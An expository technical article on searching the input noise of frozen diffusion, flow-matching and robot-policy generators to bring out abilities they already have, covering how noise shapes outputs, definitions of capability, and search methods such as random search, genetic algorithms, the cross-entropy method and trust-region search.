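# Searching the input noise of a frozen generative model to elicit what it can already do

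## What a generator's input noise is, and what it means to elicit an ability

A generative model is a trained program that turns random numbers into an output, such as an image, a protein structure or a robot's next movements. In *You've Got a Golden Ticket*, Patil, Biza and colleagues (2026) used such models to make a simulated robot arm pick up a cube. The arm succeeded in 38.5% of attempts when the model drew fresh random numbers as usual, and in about 96% when it reused one well-chosen set. The model's weights, the values it learned in training, were the same in both cases. The success rates are averages over four separately trained models, each with its own best set.

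The model is a generator, and the random numbers are its input noise. Noise search means choosing those numbers by their results. The generator is frozen if its weights stay fixed for the whole search. Whether the cube-picking model was able to do the job reliably all along depends on how noise becomes an output and on what "able" means.

### From noise to output

Most of the generators in this line of work are diffusion models or flow-matching models. A diffusion model learns by undoing damage. Training takes a clean example x₀ and mixes it with Gaussian noise ε, numbers drawn independently from a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1:

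xᵢ = aᵢx₀ + √(1 − aᵢ²) ε

The factor aᵢ shrinks from nearly 1 to nearly 0 as i rises from 1 to n, so xₙ is almost pure noise. A neural network sees xᵢ and i and learns to estimate ε, with the squared error as its loss. Lai, Song and colleagues (2025), in *The Principles of Diffusion Models*, describe how generation then runs in the other direction:

1. Draw xₙ from the standard Gaussian. This is the input noise.
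2. Let the network estimate the noise in the current xᵢ. Subtracting the estimate gives a guess at the clean output.
3. Move part of the way towards that guess, which gives xᵢ₋₁. Some samplers also add a little fresh noise.
4. Repeat until x₀, the finished output.

The network takes a prompt or a camera image as an extra input at every step. Its first guesses are blurry because the best estimate from near-pure noise is an average over many possible clean examples. Early steps settle the overall structure, and later ones add detail. The original method typically needs 1,000 steps.

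Flow matching, introduced by Lipman and colleagues, replaces the noising schedule with a path. *Causality–Δ* (2026) describes the common version, in which training pairs a noise vector z with a data example x and joins them by a straight line, xₜ = (1 − t)z + tx, with t running from 0 to 1. The velocity along that line is x − z. Many such lines cross at any point, and the network learns the average of their velocities there. *Image Generation Models* (2026) explains that training is plain regression and doesn't require simulating the path. Generation starts at a fresh z and follows the learned velocity in small steps until t = 1. Because the network has learned averages, the generated path usually bends and need not end at a training example.

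In both kinds of model, z has as many entries as what the network denoises. The cube-picking model plans eight movements of four numbers each, so its z has 32 numbers. The image model Stable Diffusion XL denoises a compressed image, so its z is an array of 4 × 128 × 128 values, or 65,536 numbers. *Golden RPG* (Li, 2026) adjusts this array before generation begins.

### What the noise fixes and what it leaves open

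It helps to write the generator as a function:

x = G(z, c, r)

Here x is the output, z is the input noise, c is the prompt or observation, and r is any randomness that remains once z and c are fixed. How much r matters depends first on the sampler, the procedure that carries out the denoising steps.

Lai and colleagues show that one trained diffusion network can generate samples in two ways. One solves an ordinary differential equation (ODE), in which each small step is determined by the current state alone. The other solves a stochastic differential equation (SDE), which makes a stronger correction towards likely data at each step and then adds fresh noise. If the network is exact, both give the same distribution of outputs, so someone looking at thousands of images from one sampler could not tell which it was.

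The difference between the ODE and the SDE matters a lot for noise search. Suppose the data are single numbers with mean 10 and standard deviation 2. The ODE then amounts to x = 10 + 2z, so z = 1.5 gives 13 every time. Training mixes in so much noise that xₙ retains almost no trace of x₀, and an exact stochastic reversal leaves the start and finish just as weakly related. Starting from z = 1.5, the SDE therefore returns values spread around 10 almost as widely as if z were unknown. A family of samplers lies between the two, with more or less added noise and the same overall distribution.

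Experiments with images are consistent with this. *Denoising Diffusion Implicit Models* (2020) introduced DDIM, a deterministic sampler whose output depends only on the starting noise, z. Images made from the same z in 20 steps and in 1,000 steps mostly shared their high-level features and differed in small details. The earlier sampler in *Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models* (2020), DDPM, also adds random noise during sampling. In a test with a model of celebrity faces, images that branched from the same partly denoised image late in the process still shared pose, hair colour and expression. Under DDPM, then, the noise added during sampling, rather than z, determines much of the content.

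Robotics has largely settled on DDIM because it needs fewer steps. Patil and colleagues point out that the initial noise is then the only source of randomness in the policy, the program that chooses a robot's actions from what it observes. But r can still include randomness from outside the policy. If x is a whole attempt at picking up a cube, G has to include the simulated world as well as the policy, and r includes where the cube happens to lie. Other generators pass their result to a second model that makes its own random choices, which also belong to r.

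### Scores, success rates and access

A search needs a scorer to give each output a number. The scorer can be a program, another model, a simulator or a person. For the cube, it checks whether the cube has left the ground. In the simplest case, an output either succeeds or fails. For a fixed noise vector z, let p(z, c) be the probability of success as r varies. The base success rate is the probability of success when z also varies as usual. If the generator draws z once per output, this rate is the average of p(z, c) over Gaussian draws of z.

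The base rate in that setting is an average over noise vectors, so at least one vector must do as well as the base rate or better. The open questions are how much better the best vectors are and whether a search can find them. Robot policies lack this guarantee. The cube-picking policy normally draws new noise each time it plans a movement, many times in one attempt, so holding one vector throughout is a different procedure. It could have done worse than the usual one, and Patil and colleagues remark that one might well expect it to.

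Noise search requires only black-box access. The searcher sets z and c, runs the generator and scores the output, without seeing the weights, gradients or intermediate steps. Most methods of improving a model need more access than this, but many public services don't provide even this much. A service that accepts only a text prompt gives the user no control over z. If it also accepts a seed, the number from which a computer derives its random draws, the user can try many ordinary noise vectors and keep the best, but cannot move from a good vector to a slightly different one.

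Searches of this kind began with generative adversarial networks (GANs), which turn noise into an output in a single pass and train against a second network that separates real examples from generated ones. In *Evolving Mario Levels in the Latent Space*, Volz, Schrum and colleagues (2018) credit Bontrager and colleagues with the first, a search for artificial fingerprints that match as many people as possible. Volz, Schrum and colleagues trained a GAN on one level of the game *Super Mario Bros* and used an evolutionary algorithm to choose its 32 input numbers, scoring at most 1,000 candidates per run. The search came close to almost every requested share of ground tiles. When the scoring included a game-playing program, it found levels that require many jumps or hardly any, though some results were unplayable or had broken tiles. This showed that scores alone could guide a search of a trained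 generator's input noise. For diffusion models, Mao, Wang and Aizawa (2023), in *The Lottery Ticket Hypothesis in Denoising*, found that small blocks of starting noise tend to become particular objects, even when moved to another noise image or used with another prompt. Building the noise from suitable blocks raised the share of objects that Stable Diffusion put in the requested place from 12.14% to 21.94%. Their method uses the model's internal attention values, so it is not black-box search, but it showed that some noise suits some content. Li recounts that the dominant view had been that starting noise carries no information. Work has since moved to choosing or predicting that noise for frozen diffusion and flow models.

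### Support and elicitation

A frozen generator limits what any search can find. Patil and colleagues put the limit at the policy's support, the set of outputs that it can produce with non-negligible probability. The probability requirement is needed because every array of pixels has some noise vector z that produces it. Lai and colleagues note that, under mild smoothness conditions, the ODE maps noise to outputs one-to-one and covers the whole space. The existence of such a z therefore shows nothing about a model, and the relevant test is whether ordinary Gaussian draws ever come near it.

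A search can also drift towards vectors that ordinary sampling would almost never produce. The noise that Mao and colleagues assembled from selected blocks no longer followed the Gaussian distribution, but Stable Diffusion still made good images from most of it and failed only when the noise was extremely non-Gaussian. A generator's range of possible outputs also differs from its training data. On an obstacle-avoidance task, a few of the 300 fixed noise vectors that Patil and colleagues tried made the robot take a route that appears in none of its demonstrations.

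Elicitation means getting a model to show an ability it already has, rather than teaching it a new one. *The Master Key Hypothesis* (2026) makes the same distinction between latent capabilities, which prompting or steering can bring out, and absent ones, which need training. One developer's safety framework, excerpted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), uses the term more loosely and counts fine-tuning, which is further training, as a form of "capability elicitation". Safety testers have a practical reason to use a broad definition. According to *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025), assessing some hazards requires eliciting the dangerous capability first, and current tests are generally not sufficient to rule out a harmful capability.

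Noise search fits the narrow sense of elicitation better than fine-tuning does, because it leaves G unchanged. Frozen weights do not fully establish that the ability was already in G, though, because a search that evaluates thousands of outputs with the scorer can encode in z some of the scorer's information about what makes an output good.

### Three senses of "can"

People who argue over whether a model "can" do something often mean different things by the word. They may mean that the model can produce the output at all, that it does so often, or that a user could get the output on demand.

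Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) give numerical thresholds for the first two in *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?*. They address a dispute over whether reinforcement learning teaches language models new skills or only brings out old ones, but the thresholds apply to anything that can be sampled repeatedly. If 128 attempts at a task contain no success, the true success rate is probably below 3/128, or about 2.3%, and they say a model cannot do tasks below that rate. They call a task feasible if its success rate is at least 12.5%, an average of one success in eight attempts, and transitional if the rate is between the two thresholds.

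The lower threshold depends heavily on how many attempts one makes, because saying that a model "cannot" do a task always means that it did not succeed in some number of tries. Wang and colleagues give the example of a problem with five independent steps, each of which the model gets right 30% of the time. The whole chain then succeeds in 0.3⁵, or about 0.24%, of attempts, which puts it among the impossible tasks. The chance of at least one success in k attempts is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ, which is here 27% for 128 attempts and 91% for 1,000.

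The upper threshold is generous. Even at a 12.5% success rate, eight attempts all fail about a third of the time. By this standard the cube-picking policy was already capable before any search, at 38.5%, a rate too low for a factory. Other definitions require consistency as well as a success rate. In *The Master Key Hypothesis*, a capability has to persist under small changes to the question and the prompt. *Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement* (2026) treats it as a pattern over many similar cases, which no single output can establish.

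A generator can produce an output on demand even if it rarely produces it from random noise. Suppose a deterministic image generator produces the wanted picture once in 1,000 draws. Saving the z from that draw and reusing it raises the success rate for the same prompt from 0.1% to 100%. But this only replays one output, and is little evidence of what the same z would do with a different prompt. The cube is a harder case because its starting position varies within an area of about 50 by 30 centimetres, so a fixed noise vector has to produce different movements each time. Patil and colleagues measured the 96% success rate on attempts that they had held out of the search.

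## How the input noise shapes what comes out

A search can improve on ordinary sampling only if noise vectors differ in what they tend to produce. For one vector to work for many prompts or camera images, some of its effect must also carry over when the prompt or image changes. And a search can do better than trying vectors at random only if the vectors near a good one tend to be good too.

### Preferences of the noise and of the prompt

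In *Retrieving and Refining Winning Noise Tickets for Diffusion-Based Motion Generation*, Ota, Yu and colleagues (2026) looked for such tendencies in MDM, a diffusion model that turns a sentence into an animated human movement. They fixed four seeds, and so four noise vectors, and grouped prompts by kind of action, direction of movement and part of the body. For each seed and group, they generated ten movements from varied prompts. A second model, which converts sentences and movements into comparable lists of features, scored how closely each movement matched its prompt. The researchers averaged the ten scores and expressed each average relative to that seed's own mean and spread.

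The four seeds had different profiles, most clearly for direction and body part, but four is a small sample. Because the rescaling gives every seed the same spread, the comparison shows which prompts each seed suited best but not how much better it suited them.

The researchers then reversed the test, fixing three prompts, "the person walks", "runs" and "jumps", and scoring each with 1,000 seeds. For some prompts, only a small share of seeds matched very well, while for others the scores varied more broadly. So a bias towards some direction or body part came from the seed, but how much the choice of seed mattered depended on the prompt. This affects how many seeds a search needs to try. If 10% of seeds suit a prompt, 29 random draws give a 95% chance of including one. If only 1% do, it takes 299.

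Noise also affects the output when there is no prompt. Ota and colleagues generated movements from 10,000 noise vectors with an empty prompt and, for each text description in a test set, picked the vector whose movement matched it best. When they ran MDM from these vectors, still with an empty prompt, a separate evaluation model ranked the right description first in 25.0% of cases, against 3.7% for random noise. For MotionLCM, a model that generates a movement in one step, the figures were 40.4% and 3.4%. For real human movements, the figure was 51.1%. Some gain was to be expected, because a deterministic sampler reproduces the movement for which the researchers chose the vector, but the result shows that the noise alone can determine which of many recognisable actions appears.

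Supplying the text is a harder test, because the text also guides what the model produces. The chosen noise still helped, though much less. The right description ranked in the top three in 80.4% of cases for MDM, up from 76.3%, and in 85.5% for MotionLCM, up from 83.5%. According to Ota and colleagues, the effect carries over because at each step the sampler mixes a prediction made with the prompt and one made without it, so the noise's own tendency keeps contributing. They also prove that if the prompt shifts a movement's features by at most δ, the match score changes by at most δ, but they assume such a limit exists and don't measure δ.

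*ε̃* (Lee, Shin and colleagues, 2026) studied three vision-language-action models, which are robot policies that take camera images and a written instruction. The study ran 64 noise vectors under 120 combinations of scene and instruction, and compared each planned movement with the average plan for the same situation. A given noise vector pushed the plan in much the same direction whatever the robot saw or was asked to do. For GR00T N1.7, the average cosine (1 means the same direction) between the same vector's pushes in two different situations was 0.87 on one dataset and 0.95 on another.

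The push comes from the average of the noise in each coordinate. A policy's noise vector holds one number per step for each coordinate of the movement, and over a limited number of steps these numbers rarely average exactly zero. If the numbers for the vertical coordinate average below zero, the robot tends to aim low. Across the three models, the cosine between these averages and the resulting push was 0.98, 0.96 and 0.87. Reversing the sign of every number in the noise tended to reverse the push.

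A noise vector that consistently biases a policy's actions can help on some tasks and hurt on others. Patil and colleagues tested single noise vectors with one policy on ten tasks in LIBERO-Goal, a simulated benchmark. One vector succeeded in every attempt at one task, compared with 72% for ordinary noise, but failed every attempt at four others. The best all-round vector matched or beat ordinary noise on seven of the ten tasks, but on another it cut the success rate from 68% to 18%. One possible reason is that a tendency to aim low could help with one object but hurt with another.

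In some image models, by contrast, swapping one ordinary noise vector for another changes the image little. In *It's Never Too Late*, Harrington, Koepke and colleagues (2026) generated sets of four images per prompt and estimated that each set amounted to about two distinct images, for both SDXL-Turbo and Flux.1 [schnell]. When they adjusted the noise using gradients, SDXL-Turbo's figure rose to the maximum of four, with no loss on a measure of image quality that the adjustment also rewarded. The frozen model could therefore produce more variety than ordinary draws reveal. But the method constrains only the length of the noise vector, keeping it close to typical, so some of this variety may come from vectors that ordinary sampling would almost never produce.

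### The neighbourhood of a good noise vector

In *Scaling Image and Video Generation via Test-Time Evolutionary Search*, He, Liang and colleagues (2025) tested whether noise vectors close to a good one also tend to produce good images. They took noise vectors and partly denoised images from two image models, Stable Diffusion 2.1 and Flux.1-dev, and plotted them in two dimensions with t-SNE, a method that tries to keep neighbouring points together. They coloured each point by its finished image's score from ImageReward, a model of human preferences. Neighbouring points tended to have similar scores, and the researchers concluded that good vectors are not isolated. Their search method, EvoSearch, relies on this.

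The map is weak evidence for an effect of the initial noise, because it doesn't include a measure of how strongly neighbours agree. Neighbours may also not be meaningfully close. The noise for a Stable Diffusion 2.1 image of this size has 16,384 numbers, and two independent Gaussian vectors of that length are about 181 units apart, give or take 1. If the plotted vectors were independent draws, each one's nearest neighbour was hardly nearer than the rest.

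A real test of the neighbourhood needs a deliberate small step. EvoSearch takes one by mixing a good vector z with fresh Gaussian noise ε:

z′ = √(1 − β²) z + βε

The square root keeps the variance at 1. He and colleagues used β = 0.3 for images. At that value, z′ has a correlation of 0.95 with z and is about a fifth as far from z as an independent draw would be.

The motion experiments happen to include a test of this kind. Ota and colleagues picked noise vectors for MotionLCM as before and refined them with gradients. Together, the two steps raised the share of movements whose description ranked first from 54.8% to 58.0%. They then added Gaussian jitter with a standard deviation of 0.5 to every number in the vectors, which moved each vector by about a third of its distance from an independent draw. The share fell only to 56.9%, so about two thirds of the improvement survived. The improvement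 was small, but this is direct evidence that vectors near a good one are better than average.

Ota and colleagues also give a theoretical reason to expect this. Suppose that the velocity the sampler follows never changes faster than L times the change in its input. Two outputs can then differ by at most a fixed multiple of the difference between their noise vectors:

‖G(z) − G(z′)‖ ≤ eᴸ ‖z − z′‖

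If the scorer is also smooth, every vector with a good score is surrounded by a small ball of vectors that score at least half as well. The theorem puts no lower limit on the ball's size. The sampler can stretch a difference between vectors by a factor of 2.7 when L = 1 and 22,000 when L = 10. Scores can therefore change abruptly between search steps of any practical size, even though the landscape is mathematically smooth.

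### Broad and fine changes

The direction of a step matters as well as its length. In *Spectral Evolution Search*, Ye, Duan and colleagues (2026) added changes of equal total size to the noise of an image model, Stable Diffusion XL, in eight bands of spatial frequency. Low-frequency changes vary slowly across the image, and high-frequency changes flip from one point to the next. Averaged over 100 prompts, the effect on the output fell steadily from the lowest band to the highest. In their sample images, low-frequency changes rearranged the picture, while high-frequency changes had hardly any visible effect.

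Their derivation follows a small change in the noise through the deterministic sampler:

1. At each moment, the change grows or shrinks according to how the sampler's velocity responds to a slightly different input.
2. This response has two parts. One shrinks all changes equally as the noise fades. The other comes from the network's guess at the clean image and amplifies changes that resemble image content.
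3. An ideal network acts like a filter. At each frequency it keeps a share SNR/(SNR + 1) of the signal, where SNR is the ratio of image power to noise power.
4. Gaussian noise has equal power at all frequencies, but the power of images falls with frequency ω roughly as ω^(−β). Low frequencies therefore emerge from the noise first. Until its frequency emerges, a change shrinks along with the noise. Afterwards it grows along with the image.
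5. Over the whole run, the effect of a change is proportional to ω^(−β/2).

Ye and colleagues measured β ≈ 1.29 for the compressed images that Stable Diffusion XL works with. By the formula, doubling the frequency then cuts the effect by about 36%, and an eightfold increase leaves about a quarter of it. The derivation assumes that the change is small and that frequencies don't influence one another. Neither assumption holds exactly in a real network.

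The quantity ω^(−β/2) is, up to a constant, the standard deviation of the images at that frequency. The same rule gave x = 10 + 2z for single numbers with a standard deviation of 2. Lee and colleagues reach a matching formula for robots by treating the possible movements in a given situation as Gaussian:

x = μ + Σ^(1/2) z

Here μ is the average plan and Σ describes how the movement's steps vary together. From this, the paper shows that the expected push is a positive multiple of the noise's average over time. That average is the noise's lowest-frequency component in time, so the robot and image results both fit the rule that noise has the most influence in the directions in which the data vary most. The rule is exact only for Gaussian data.

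Other experiments support this. Harrington and colleagues replaced ordinary noise with mildly "pink" noise, which has the same variance but more of it at low frequencies. The average perceptual difference between images from the same prompt rose by 13% for SDXL-Turbo and 18% for Flux.1 [schnell]. The quality score hardly changed for SDXL-Turbo and fell slightly for Flux.1 [schnell], from 0.304 to 0.297. In Ye and colleagues' own searches, varying only the low frequencies gave an aesthetic score of 6.49, compared with 5.84 for the high frequencies and 5.66 for a random set of directions the same size as the low-frequency set.

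Lee and colleagues subtracted the average over time from each noise vector given to a robot policy. This raised the success rate of the policy π₀.₅ on the LIBERO benchmark from 93.8% to 96.7% without further training, and removing a similar amount of noise in other ways helped less. The same subtraction raised the success rate of GR00T N1.7 on other simulated tasks by only 0.4 to 2.0 percentage points.

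These measurements show how much the output changes, but its score may change by a different amount. For example, a score for the legibility of small print could depend on details that contribute little to the overall difference between two images.

### Why the landscape can look rough

Patil and colleagues describe the landscape for robot policies as "highly non-smooth" and say that nearby noise vectors can lead to substantially different actions. They give this as a reason to avoid gradient-based methods but report no measurement of it. They also accept that denoising transforms each vector smoothly. One of their searches moves step by step towards the average of its best vectors and needs fewer attempts than random guessing. This would be hard to explain if good vectors were scattered at random.

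Part of the disagreement may come from how far apart the compared noise vectors are. Suppose a robot can pass an obstacle on either side, and its training data contain only sideways positions close to −1 or +1. A deterministic sampler then sends nearly every negative z to a position near −1 and nearly every positive z to one near +1. A small step in z usually changes almost nothing, but a step across zero changes the route, and longer steps cross more boundaries of this kind. Averaging over many small steps would make the mapping look smooth, while comparing pairs of vectors on either side of a boundary would make it look rough.

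The scorer can also make the score change abruptly as the noise changes. ImageReward gives a graded score, so a slightly worse picture scores slightly lower. But many robot tasks count only success or failure, so a grip that lands a few millimetres further out can change the score from 1 to 0 even though the planned movement has hardly changed. Averaging over many starting positions makes the score change more gradually, because a small change in the noise then alters the outcome of only some attempts.

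Robots also act many times in one attempt. Lee and colleagues note that one inaccurate movement changes what the robot sees next and can cause a cascade of failures. They add that recovery is especially hard once an object has moved, as when a cube falls off a stack. If each round of planning enlarged a small difference by 10%, thirty rounds would enlarge it 17-fold. A policy that corrects its mistakes would shrink the difference, so the roughness should vary from task to task. An image generator gets no such feedback because it produces its picture in one run.

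This account fits the findings on both sides, but it is still an inference. None of these groups ran the experiment that would settle it, which is to shift a robot's input noise by measured distances and record both the planned movement and whether the whole attempt succeeded.

### Learned noise for video

*Does Semantic Noise Initialization Transfer from Images to Videos?* (Jing, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests whether an image-generation method called golden noise also works for video. In the image version, researchers first find noise vectors that suit their prompts, then train a small network to turn ordinary noise into noise of that kind. Jing and colleagues trained such a network for a frozen VideoCrafter-type video model, rather than reusing particular noise vectors from the image version.

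They used 100 prompts with five seeds each. For each prompt and seed, they made one video from the ordinary noise and one from the altered noise, keeping everything else the same. They averaged the scores over the five seeds and compared the two results prompt by prompt, which removes the large differences in difficulty between prompts. Their main measure was the temporal-style score from the video benchmark VBench, chosen because it captures flicker and jitter.

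The temporal score rose from 0.0770 to 0.0787, a gain of 0.00175, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.00066 to 0.00417. A permutation test, which flips the sign of each prompt's difference at random, gave a p-value of 0.1687, so a difference at least this large would arise about 17% of the time if the altered noise had no effect. The interval includes gains of up to about 5% of the baseline score, so the study rules out a large average benefit to the temporal score but not a small one. Consistency of subject and background each rose by 0.0002, while aesthetic quality fell by 0.003 and imaging quality by 0.007.

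The altered noise also always stayed close to the original, differing by 11% of the original vector's length, or about 8% of the distance to an independent draw. Failure to improve videos with such a small change is weak evidence about whether much better noise vectors exist further away.

Jing and colleagues looked for an explanation in the direction the network moves the noise, and repeated the noise measurement on a second model, Open-Sora2. In that model, the network moved different seeds for the same prompt in fairly similar directions, with an average cosine of 0.63. In VideoCrafter the average was only 0.20, which suggests a weak or unstable signal. By their measure, rapid changes over time made up 60% of the move's power in VideoCrafter and 86% in Open-Sora2. They suspect that these changes add flicker and cancel any benefit. The rule about directions of variation suggests that rapid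 changes in the noise may instead have little influence on most videos, because most videos change smoothly from frame to frame. Neither explanation has been tested causally yet.

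## How the search for better noise works

The simplest noise search is random search, also known as best-of-N. It draws N noise vectors from the usual distribution, generates an output from each and keeps the vector with the best score. It ignores any similarity between neighbouring vectors. Adaptive methods use the scores so far to choose which vectors to try next.

### Random search

If each draw succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success in N draws is 1 − (1 − p)ᴺ, the formula given earlier for repeated attempts. If one noise vector in 1,000 gives the wanted output, 1,000 draws include a success 63% of the time, and 3,000 draws do so 95% of the time. When p is small, reaching a 95% chance of success takes about 3/p draws, so an output that is ten times rarer takes ten times as many draws to find. If much randomness remains once the vector is fixed, a single success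 may be luck, and the search has to score each vector several times.

When scores are graded, each extra draw raises the expected best score by less than the one before. If the scores follow a bell curve, the best of 10 draws is on average 1.5 standard deviations above the mean, the best of 100 is 2.5 above, and the best of 1,000 is 3.2 above. Ye and colleagues saw this pattern with Stable Diffusion XL, where the gains from random search levelled off after about 200 images.

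Random search has no settings to tune, and all its draws can run at the same time. The best draw is still an ordinary sample, so the generator would produce one as good about once in N attempts without a search. But random search doesn't use the results of earlier draws, so the 3,000th draw is no more likely to succeed than the first.

### What the adaptive methods keep between rounds

Zero-order local search uses scores but no gradients. It keeps one noise vector at a time, makes a batch of slightly altered copies, scores them, moves to the best one and repeats. Schweiger, Cremers and Ram (2026), in *Trust-Region Noise Search for Black-Box Alignment of Diffusion and Flow Models*, made the copies by adding Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.1. These small steps exploit the similarity between neighbouring vectors, but they leave the search dependent on its starting point.

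A genetic algorithm keeps a population of vectors. Jajal, Eliopoulos and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Alignment of Diffusion Models via Evolutionary Algorithms*, got their best image scores with one called CoSyNE and a population of 16. Each round has three operations:

- Selection picks the parents. In a tournament, the algorithm takes a few vectors at random and makes the best of them a parent.
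- Crossover combines two parents. The child takes each of its numbers from one parent or the other at random.
- Mutation adds a little Gaussian noise to the child, with a standard deviation of about 0.1.

Crossover makes large jumps when the parents are unrelated. If a child takes half its numbers from each parent, its distance from either one is about 71% of the distance between two independent draws. The jumps shrink as members of the population become more closely related. Jajal and colleagues found that the spread of scores in the population of CoSyNE, a genetic algorithm, fell quickly, and that larger tournaments made it fall faster. They recommend genetic algorithms for short searches.

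EvoSearch, by He and colleagues, also uses tournaments but has no crossover. It carries a few of the best vectors into the next round unchanged and fills the remaining places with mutated copies of the parents.

The cross-entropy method keeps a probability distribution instead of particular vectors. In the usual version, each number in the noise has its own mean and variance, which start at 0 and 1. In every round, the method draws candidates from the distribution, scores them, and resets the means and variances to those of the best few, called the elites.

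The generator in the earlier example, x = 10 + 2z, has a single noise number, z. If the scorer gives the highest score to an output of 13, the best value of z is 1.5. Each round of the search draws six values of z and keeps the three whose outputs are closest to 13.

| | Round 1 | Round 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Distribution of z | mean 0, standard deviation 1 | mean 1.0, standard deviation 0.62 |
| Draws | −1.3, −0.7, −0.2, 0.3, 0.9, 1.8 | 0.1, 0.6, 0.9, 1.2, 1.4, 1.9 |
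| Outputs | 7.4, 8.6, 9.6, 10.6, 11.8, 13.6 | 10.2, 11.2, 11.8, 12.4, 12.8, 13.8 |
| Elites | 0.3, 0.9, 1.8 | 1.2, 1.4, 1.9 |
| New mean | 3.0/3 = 1.0 | 4.5/3 = 1.5 |
| New variance | (0.7² + 0.1² + 0.8²)/3 = 0.38 | (0.3² + 0.1² + 0.4²)/3 = 0.087 |
| New standard deviation | 0.62 | 0.29 |

In a third round, about two thirds of the outputs would fall between 12.4 and 13.6.

The narrowing helps only if the elites score well because of their noise and not by luck. Even when scores are random, five elites have on average 80% of the variance of the distribution they came from. After ten such rounds, the variance is down to about a tenth, and the search is concentrated on a small region that it reached by chance.

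The covariance matrix adaptation evolution strategy, or CMA-ES, keeps a mean, a spread and a record of the mean's recent movement. The mean moves towards the better half of each batch. The method takes longer steps when the mean moves in much the same direction for several rounds, and shorter steps when the moves cancel out. The full method also learns which noise numbers should change together, which takes a table with a row and a column for every number. That table has 268 million entries for the 16,384 numbers of Stable Diffusion 1.5, and 4.3 billion for Stable Diffusion XL. Schweiger and colleagues therefore tested the diagonal version, which keeps only one variance per number. Jajal and colleagues tested two related methods, SNES and PGPE, which use the scored candidates to estimate which direction raises the expected score, then shift the distribution that way.

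Trust-region search keeps several vectors, each with its own search radius. Schweiger and colleagues' version, TRS, runs as follows on image models:

1. Spend a fifth of the budget on ordinary random draws, and make the best 15 vectors the centres of 15 regions.
2. Create new candidates around the centres. For each one, choose a share between 10% and 90%, change about that share of the noise numbers at random and leave the rest alone. The changes start with a standard deviation of about 0.23.
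3. Score the candidates. After three successes in a row, multiply the region's width by 1.5. After three failures in a row, divide it by 1.5.
4. Move the centres to the best 15 vectors found so far in any region, and return to step 2.

TRS adapts an older method, TuRBO, which keeps its regions separate and fits a statistical model to predict scores. Schweiger and colleagues dropped the model because it contributed little, which they attribute to the noise space being too nonlinear to predict from few evaluations. Selecting the best vectors from all the regions together worked better than keeping the regions separate, because the search spends less effort exploring many areas and more refining the few that turn out well.

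### Keeping the noise typical

Each entry of a Gaussian noise vector has variance 1, so the vector's squared length is on average equal to its number of entries. A vector with 16,384 entries therefore has a length close to √16,384 = 128, and almost every draw has a length between 126 and 130. Training prepares the generator only for starting vectors in this range.

Mutation by simple addition takes the noise out of this range. Ten added mutations with a standard deviation of 0.3 raise the variance of each entry to 1 + 10 × 0.3² = 1.9, and the length to 128 × √1.9, or about 176. The generator was not trained on starting noise of that length. Even one such mutation gives a length of 134, about eight standard deviations above the mean. The network probably removes roughly the usual amount of noise and leaves the surplus in the image.

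Schweiger and colleagues saw noise in images once a region's width exceeded about 1.6, which makes the vector about 10% longer than normal if every entry changes. When they changed only 5% of the entries, images stayed coherent up to a width of 6.4, which makes the vector about 8% longer. The lengths are nearly the same although the widths differ by a factor of four, which suggests that the vector's total length sets the limit. However, the comparison covers only one prompt and relies on judging the images by eye.

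*HyperNet-Adaptation for Diffusion-Based Test Case Generation* (Weissl, Riccio and colleagues, 2026) measured this drift in GIFTbench, a tool that searches a diffusion model's noise for images that a classifier gets wrong. GIFTbench adds Gaussian noise in every round, may double the size of the mutation if a round brings no improvement, and clips any entry that leaves the starting range. Weissl and colleagues counted a vector as atypical if its squared length exceeded a value that only 1% of ordinary draws exceed. Their runs lasted 28 rounds on average for everyday objects and 9 for driving scenes. They estimated that a vector had a more than 50% chance of being atypical after that many rounds, apparently by simulating the mutations rather than measuring saved vectors. Clipping did not solve the problem, because it distorts the bell curve. In most settings, the noise failed a test for being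 Gaussian within the first 5% of rounds.

In this case the scorer did not keep the search from spoiling images, since a spoiled image can also fool a classifier. Human raters found the intended object in 46% of GIFTbench's images, compared with 79% for Weissl and colleagues' own method, HyNeA. Drift may explain part of the difference, but the two methods also used different generators, and the GIFTbench ratings covered only pizzas and teddy bears.

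The first of two standard repairs is to rescale the vector to a length of 128 after each mutation. This corrects only the length. For example, a vector of 16,384 ones has a length of exactly 128 but looks nothing like noise.

The second is to mix the vector with fresh noise instead of adding noise to it. EvoSearch's mutation rule from the previous section, z′ = √(1 − β²) z + βε, keeps the variance at 1, so z′ is a Gaussian draw whenever z is. After ten mutations with β = 0.3, the expected length is still about 128, and the correlation with the original vector is 0.62. Each mutation also removes 9% of any surplus variance, which gradually corrects earlier errors. Selection can still favour unusual vectors, but mutation alone no longer increases their length.

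Noise vectors don't need correcting after crossover. Jajal and colleagues prove that a child of two independent Gaussian vectors is also Gaussian, because each entry comes unchanged from one parent or the other. Selected parents aren't independent Gaussian draws, so the proof holds exactly only for the first step. But the child's expected squared length always lies between those of its parents, so crossover doesn't make the vectors steadily longer. The same paper tests a search over rotations of one fixed noise vector, which can't change its length. With CoSyNE, this search scored slightly lower than searching the noise directly.

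Methods that keep a distribution have the opposite problem, because averaging makes vectors shorter. The mean of five independent noise vectors has a length of only about 57. The cross-entropy method avoids this by drawing new vectors from its distribution. The square of the elites' mean plus their variance equals their average squared value, so new draws have, on average, the same squared length as the elites. SNES and PGPE adjust the mean and spread in other ways. Jajal and colleagues found that starting these two methods at mean 0 and variance 1 soon led to poor images, so they started them in a small region around one ordinary noise vector.

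### Making the search smaller

A search limited to a few hundred images gets very little information about the 65,536 numbers in Stable Diffusion XL's starting noise. Ye and colleagues' Spectral Evolution Search (SES) therefore varies only the low frequencies, which influence the image most. It splits the noise with a wavelet transform, which separates broad patterns from fine ones at several scales. At the default setting, 256 numbers describe the broadest patterns. SES runs the cross-entropy method on those numbers, with ten candidates and five elites per round, and freezes the rest. The transform preserves the Gaussian distribution, so each of the 256 numbers starts out as standard Gaussian noise.

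Ye and colleagues got the aesthetic score of 6.49 mentioned earlier by running SES with 200 images per search. With the same budget, the cross-entropy method scored only 5.96 when it searched all 65,536 numbers in the noise. Plain random search scored 6.35 in the main comparison, and random search restricted to the low frequencies scored 6.28. Neither adapting the search nor restricting it to low frequencies helped on its own, so the gain came from combining them.

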